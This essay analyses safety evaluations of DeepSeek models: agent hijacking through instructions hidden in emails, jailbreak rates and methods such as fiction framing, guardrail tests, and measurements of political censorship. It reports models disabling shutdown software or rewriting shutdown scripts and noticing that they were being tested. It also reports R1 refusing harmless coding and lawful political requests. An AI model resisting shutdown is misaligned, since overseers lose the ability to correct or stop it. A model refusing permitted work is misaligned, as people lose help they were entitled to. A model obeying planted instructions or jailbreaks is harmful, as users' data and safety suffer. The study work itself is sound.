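CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login details. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-step login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

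In a hijacking test, the user asks for nothing harmful, so the test doesn't measure whether the model refuses users' requests. DeepSeek's safety standards mostly concern the text of replies. They forbid the assistant to pretend that it can send emails or transfer files, which is sensible for a chatbot but doesn't help when an agent can actually do these things. The API terms leave such risks to the developer using the API, who must prevent "misuse and abuse" of the product.

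### Whether the national framing distorts the results

CAISI carried out the evaluation under an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to assess Chinese models. At the start of the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and describes dependence on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement presents scores for cost, popularity and political content as well as security.

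Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the evaluation a political hit piece. Its best point is that the evaluation blurs the differences between using DeepSeek's own app or API, running the weights at home, and using a copy hosted by another company. Only the first sends a user's data to DeepSeek. The distinction matters just as much for refusals, because the app has a filter that a copy run at home lacks.

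Hartford also complained that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, and argued that including them would have shown that open models in general have fewer safeguards. CAISI did include one open model, gpt-oss, which Hartford also considers very easy to jailbreak. A wider comparison would have been useful, because Llama had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's earlier test.

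Hartford made Dolphin, the model with its safety training removed, and so has a stake in the argument. Hartford also gets R1's license wrong, but accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than the American ones and attributes this to lower spending on safety training. The politics behind the evaluation may explain which countries' models CAISI compared and how Lutnick described the results, but they don't give a reason to doubt the 94% figure.

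### From V3.2 to V4.1

DeepSeek's later models refused plain requests more reliably, though not all did. On *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), V3.2 gave harmful replies to 0.33% of plain requests and 9.6% of requests that used jailbreaks. For V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained for longer reasoning, the rates were 11.67% and 45.33%. DeepSeek released both models at the same time, so differences in its terms or in Chinese law don't explain why V3.2-Speciale gave harmful replies to plain requests about 35 times as often.

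V3.2 did less well when planning a robot's actions. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that, without a guardrail, 41.91% of malicious instructions across five kinds of jailbreak led to the harmful outcome. GPT-4o did slightly worse, at 47.74%, so this weakness was not unique to DeepSeek.

CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of V4 Pro on May 1. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation measured only abilities and cost, and this time the announcement contained no results on refusals, jailbreaks or hijacking.

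Ten days later, Pelrine and two colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI published the missing kind of test. V4-Pro refused the plain requests but complied under all three attacks. The public jailbreak written for V3.2 took an attacker about 15 minutes and succeeded every time. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were probably more useful than those of a model impaired by an attack.

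Pelrine and colleagues ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have added a filter or blocked a jailbreak that had been circulating on social media. They correctly warn that nobody can patch open weights that people have already downloaded, but that does not excuse a failure on DeepSeek's own servers. The table compares this result with the earlier ones by layer.

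| Tester | Model | Layer | Plain requests answered harmfully | Jailbroken requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | Model without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Hosted service with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| CAISI | R1-0528 | Downloaded weights | No figure announced | 94% |
| Pelrine | V4-Pro | DeepSeek's API | 0% | 98–100% |

The second and fourth rows both concern systems that DeepSeek ran, but their results under jailbreaks are at opposite extremes. The filter may protect the app but not the API, which would fit the description of the API as neutral technology. Or the filter may have been in place and the attacks got past it. Either way, DeepSeek's figure of 4.3% can't be applied to everything it hosts.

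CAISI's other evidence on V4 comes from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), a report on a competitor's model. The agency again downloaded the Chinese models, including V4, and added no safeguards, but it tested the American models with their public safeguards on. It warned that results from DeepSeek's own API might differ. This is a fair comparison of what a user gets by default from each model, but not of how well the developers trained them.

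GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and seemed harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open models CAISI had evaluated. Z.ai releases its weights and is subject to the same Chinese law as DeepSeek, so a developer can do both and still train better resistance to known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 still helped with all ten longer tasks that involved building software exploits, where the requests had no stated malicious purpose.

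In October 2026, the Beijing group Fangcun AI reported on a newer model, V4.1 Flash, which it had tested through DeepSeek's public API without funding from the company. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model behaved better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned that shutdown was near, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A short instruction had made a similar difference to Grok 4's refusals. Fangcun AI cautioned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested.

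### Whether deployers can supply the missing safeguards

DeepSeek's answer to the results from downloaded weights is in its R1 paper, which advises deployers to build their own risk control systems, with safety standards adapted to their needs. Hartford, who has little sympathy for refusals, similarly advises businesses to test any model they use and to put a separate model in front of it to screen requests and replies.

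The best evidence on this defense comes from the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed the fee in advance, but had no power to change the findings. Concordia AI tested an updated V4 Pro with and without added guardrails.

Adaptive jailbreaks, which change in response to the model's replies, cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. That gain is still smaller than the largest loss, so if the losses refer to the model without guardrails, at least one subject remained well below its score before the attacks. The guardrails also reduced how often the model rewrote shutdown scripts, from 40% to 12% of relevant tests.

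So added safeguards work, but less completely than DeepSeek's own test of R1 suggested. DeepSeek attached ready-made jailbreaks to its questions at random, whereas Concordia AI's attackers could adjust their attacks. The updated V4 Pro was at least as safe with guardrails as the comparable open models in the assessment, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

The defense is convincing when the business running the model is honest. A bank that puts V4 Pro behind a good filter protects its customers, and the bank should decide what the filter blocks. Others can also improve the weights. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version of R1, and Ticong reports that Huawei says it blocks nearly all common threats.

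It fails for people who intend harm, because they can be their own deployers. Suppose nine out of ten deployers of R1 installed a filter as good as DeepSeek's. If jailbreak attempts were spread evenly across all ten, the unsafe rate would be

0.9 × 4.3% + 0.1 × 85.9% ≈ 12.5%,

a large improvement on 85.9%. But an attacker doesn't choose at random. One who finds the unfiltered copy, or downloads the weights, still gets an unsafe reply 85.9% of the time. Refusals trained into the weights at least make such a person do some work, although CAISI notes that people who host a model themselves can also remove its refusals.

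Honest deployers may skip the filter too. DeepSeek's version needs a second large model to review flagged conversations, and it rejects some safe replies. DeepSeek published the reviewing model's instructions but not the keyword list used to flag conversations, so each deployer has to compile one. The paper recommends using a filter, but the MIT License doesn't require it.

The platform terms have a similar gap. They are written for developers who stand between DeepSeek and the public and manage the end users, but they also let individuals sign up. An individual who calls the API directly is both developer and end user, so the promise to manage end users covers no one else. Pelrine's attacks needed only this kind of access. In that situation DeepSeek is the only party able to add a safeguard, but it let a known jailbreak through every time, even though it had advised everyone else to run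 a filter.

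## DeepSeek's political controls compared with its refusals of harm

DeepSeek's filter stopped much of R1's dangerous output, but R1 avoided political topics even without the filter. The downloadable model avoided nearly all direct English questions on subjects sensitive in China, while answering many plain requests for help with weapons and cybercrime. This suggests that DeepSeek could probably have trained R1 to refuse plain harmful requests just as firmly. It is less clear that training would have stopped jailbreaks, because jailbreaks also overcame R1's political refusals.

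### Refusals, official answers and deletions

DeepSeek's products avoided political questions in different ways, and testers did not all count the same ones. R1 sometimes refused outright, but more often it gave the Chinese government's official line. When Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement in *R1dacted*, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. Whether it refused or gave the official line, R1 usually skipped the reasoning it normally displays. The researchers collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 avoided, and 97.3% of the replies gave the official line, so a tester who looked only for phrases like "I can't help with that" would have missed nearly all of them.

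The third behavior occurs only in the hosted service. Fortune watched DeepSeek's chatbot write an account of the Tiananmen Square massacre, delete it, and suggest talking about something else. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) measured such blocking in March 2025 by reading the traffic between DeepSeek's website and their browser. They sent 80 sensitive questions to V3 in English and in two written forms of Chinese, five times each. The service blocked 28 of the English questions at least once, and 30 in each form of Chinese.

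About 62% of these blocks came after V3 had begun to answer, and by then the browser had often received nearly the whole reply. The question "Who is the leader of China?" triggered a block, apparently because the answer contained Xi Jinping's name. V3 did answer that question, so the deletion is evidence about the filter and not about the model's training.

### How often R1 avoided political questions

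The measured rates for R1 run from about 2% to nearly 100%, largely because testers asked different questions and counted different replies.

The best-known figure comes from Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, which found that R1 avoided about 85% of 1,360 English prompts. Webster, a co-founder of the AI-testing software company Promptfoo, sent the prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts, and counted any reply without reasoning as censored. However, many of the prompts asked for help with something risky or illegal, such as getting around media restrictions. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the published set, so Webster's figure partly measures ordinary refusals to help with harm.

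Naseh and colleagues removed every prompt that any of three other models flagged as unsafe from their own collection, which left about 10,000 questions that only R1 avoided. Because they had chosen those questions for that reason, the collection can't be used to measure how often R1 avoids sensitive questions. To measure that, they had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 avoided every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. Its lowest rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward.

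Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found far less suppression. They took 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. DeepSeek's programming interface blocked or returned nothing for 12. In another 72 cases, R1 discussed the topic in its reasoning but gave an answer containing none of the topic's key words. This method misses any answer that gives the official line but names the topic, so it understates the extent of political control. Many of the topics were also less sensitive than Tiananmen or Taiwan. They found the most suppression on legal institutions, politics and history, and none on the environment or technology.

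The nonprofit SpeechMap.ai asked several Chinese models 50 questions. According to China Media Project (2025), R1 gave complete answers to 30% of them in Chinese and evaded or refused the rest.

| Test | System | Language | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webster | R1 through OpenRouter | English | 1,360 | About 85% avoided |
| Naseh and colleagues | R1, open-weight release | English | 2,880 | Over 90% avoided on 86 of 96 topics |
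| SpeechMap.ai | R1 | Chinese | 50 | 70% evaded or refused |
| Qiu and colleagues | R1 through DeepSeek's API | Chinese | 646 | 1.9% blocked or blank, 11.1% off topic |
| Ablove and colleagues | V3 on DeepSeek's website | English and Chinese | 80 in each form | 35–38% blocked at least once |

CAISI instead measured how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's claims. Its test had 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models, including V3.1, echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. That ratio doesn't show how common such claims were, but a later test with more questions gives a better idea. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the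 party's talking points when asked in Chinese. CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

Some of the official line may come from training data. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. But a model that drops its reasoning and recites a fixed statement seems to have been deliberately trained to do so, since it would be unlikely to learn this from state media.

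### How much of the control is in the weights

At least part of the political control is in R1's weights, because it appeared when researchers ran the model outside DeepSeek's service. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this. On 100 China-sensitive questions, the answers from DeepSeek's R1 diverged clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not.

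The skipped reasoning may explain the difference. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 usually gave a full answer once something made it start reasoning. A host that makes the model reason before every reply would therefore remove much of the political control, perhaps unintentionally.

The smaller distilled models seem to have inherited little of this control. They avoided at most 0.3% of the 10,000 questions that the full R1 had avoided. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) nevertheless found that the 70-billion-parameter version refused several topics sensitive to the party. These findings are compatible because that study used a program to search for forbidden topics, which can find refusals even if they are rare.

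### Political control in later models

DeepSeek quickly tightened political controls on its models' answers in Chinese. On SpeechMap.ai's questions, the share of complete answers fell from 52% for V3 in December 2024 to 30% for R1 in January 2025 and 2% (one of 50 questions) for R1-0528 in May 2025. China Media Project attributes the change to DeepSeek's success, which brought its founder meetings with China's leaders and led at least 72 local governments to adopt its models.

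In English, R1-0528 was slightly more open than R1. However, testers disagree about how much the language used affects the answers. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of over 100 prompts in which DeepSeek's chatbot and two Chinese rivals gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin.

The most useful evidence on V4 comes from *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models would write social media posts promoting claims spread by outlets linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. It used only claims that fact-checking had not found true and that would do serious harm if people believed them. V4 Pro promoted the claim in 61.7% of its replies and V4 Flash in 66.6%.

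The researchers also tested two kinds of harmless claims. V4 Flash wrote posts for 96% of the ordinary political claims but only 18% of the accurate claims that criticized China. V4 Pro's rate was 55 percentage points lower for the accurate criticism than for the ordinary claims. V4 Flash was more likely to write posts spreading potentially dangerous state propaganda than posts repeating true criticism of China, although the comparison is rough because the claims differed in subject.

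Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the only Chinese model in the test that did not show a sharp drop on criticism of China. Z.ai and DeepSeek are subject to the same Chinese law, so the law seems to leave developers some choice about how strictly their models avoid political subjects.

### Effects on code and financial questions

DeepSeek's political controls also affected non-political work. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested several models on questions about companies' revenue and business segments. DeepSeek's service blocked five questions about the Chinese liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, apparently because the material mentioned a political leader. It blocked the same number with R1, V3.1 and V3.2 and returned the filter's error message each time, so the filter caused the refusals. No model from outside China refused any question.

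CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found effects of political triggers in R1's weights. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase in the system prompt that said who the code was for. R1's programs had serious security flaws 19% of the time without such a phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the phrase said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

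That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 replies, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between two such sets about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions, so it could expect three or four such gaps even if the phrases had no effect. The better evidence is that code quality also fell when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike suggested that political training had led R1 to associate these groups' names with something bad, and doubted that DeepSeek had taught the model to write bad code for them.

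R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. The requests were harmless, and no filter was involved. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then said it couldn't help.

### Whether DeepSeek could have trained equally firm refusals of harm

R1 avoided more than 90% of questions on most political topics, but in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* it gave harmful replies to nearly half of the plain requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Neither test relied on a jailbreak. Since DeepSeek was able to make R1 avoid political questions, a general lack of skill or money is a poor explanation for the model's answers to plain harmful requests.

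R1 was less guarded than V3 about weapons but more guarded about politics. V3 rarely gave harmful replies to the same requests, so DeepSeek had already built a model that withheld this kind of help. V3 also avoided only about 13% of the political questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected from R1. Their way of choosing the questions exaggerates the contrast, but SpeechMap.ai, which did not choose its questions that way, found a smaller change in the same direction.

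Training a model to avoid a topic can also take very few examples. Naseh and colleagues took 1,000 examples that teach a model to reason and added 30 in which R1 had avoided a question about Taiwan. They trained a small Alibaba model on the mixture, and it then avoided 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly fell. When the added examples used a fixed refusal sentence, ten were enough to produce an avoidance rate of 98.5%.

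The best objection to the inference is that Taiwan is an easy subject to recognize. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed how much a place name can matter. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organizing a petition or writing a critical article, and changed only the cities and the government named. A DeepSeek model refused 90.3% of the requests about China and 11.1% of the same requests about foreign countries.

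No single word identifies a harmful request. A poisoner and a chemistry student may ask about the same compound, and a model that refused both would lose many legitimate users. DeepSeek can tolerate mistaken refusals on political topics. The four Chinese-developed models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42% of requests that only expressed opposition to a government, without organizing anyone. DeepSeek's model often refused these requests even though it distinguished opinion from organizing almost perfectly when asked to classify requests instead of answering them.

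Training on a narrow subject can also affect how a model handles other subjects. In the Taiwan experiment, the retrained model began to avoid other sensitive topics. With more added examples, it also skipped its reasoning more often on ordinary science questions. Equally blunt training on chemical weapons might have made R1 worse at chemistry.

This objection holds for ambiguous requests but not for the plain ones that R1 answered, many of which openly stated a harmful purpose. Google's much smaller Gemma almost never gave a harmful reply on the same test, so DeepSeek must have been able to recognize such requests.

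A second objection is that Chinese law put much more pressure on DeepSeek to control political content than to refuse harmful requests. The official refusal test covered political content and discrimination but not weapons instructions. This explains why DeepSeek would focus on political content, and it makes regulators partly responsible. It doesn't show that DeepSeek was unable to make its models refuse harmful requests too. If anything, it supports the view that the difference reflects priorities, in this case priorities set by the state.

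### Political refusals under attack

The third objection is that R1 reliably refused political questions only when they were asked directly. Webster got past the refusals by moving a question to another country or presenting it as fiction, and speculated that DeepSeek had done "the bare minimum necessary" to satisfy the authorities. Naseh and colleagues added a short piece of text to the prompt that made R1 start reasoning, and got full answers to 97.86% of the questions it had avoided. They also saw no sign of political control when they simply asked R1 to summarize or translate articles censored in China.

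People with enough computing power can remove the refusals permanently. The AI search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1 1776. In the test by Naseh and colleagues, R1 1776 did not avoid any of the roughly 10,000 questions.

But R1 1776 was somewhat less accurate. The researchers had two OpenAI models compare its answers to 600 of the questions with those the original R1 gave under their attack. One judge preferred the original in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The judges were fallible too, but this example shows that a model can answer more questions without becoming more reliable.

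If DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse harmful requests in the same way it avoided political ones, the model would have refused most harmful requests that were worded plainly. But its attack success rate might still have been close to the 100% that Cisco measured. R1's political record is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek neglected basic refusals of harm, but it does little to show that the company knew how to make a model resist jailbreaks.

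### The comparison nobody has made

Nobody appears to have tested the same DeepSeek model under the same attack with both harmless political questions and requests for serious harm. Liu and colleagues came closest. Using plain requests, they matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But randomly relabeling the eight models as Chinese or American produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and the difference disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

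The researchers then tried to overcome refusals in a separate set of 144 political requests, with up to 64 attempts at each. They overcame 87.5% of the DeepSeek model's refusals in English, 57.6% in Chinese and 26.6% in French. These results are preliminary, and the researchers did not run the same attacks on the non-political requests. The political requests concerned the methods of authoritarian rule, so a refusal might have reflected concern about harm as much as Chinese political control.

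A fair comparison would run R1 from its weights, without DeepSeek's filter, and use four sets of requests. Two sets would be political and harmless, and two would seek help with serious harm. In each pair, one set would concern a single named subject, such as Tiananmen Square or a particular nerve agent, and the other would cover many subjects with no word in common. The testers would send every request without an attack first, then use the same attacks and number of attempts for each set, in English and Chinese. The grader would count a response that repeats the Chinese government's official line as a failure to answer. With about 200 requests in each set, the testers would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 90%.

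If R1 refused requests about Tiananmen much more reliably than requests about the nerve agent, ease of recognition could not explain the difference, but DeepSeek's priorities probably would. If it refused reliably on both named subjects and poorly on both broad sets, ease of recognition would be the better explanation. Repeating the test through DeepSeek's own API would show whether the filter also favored politics.
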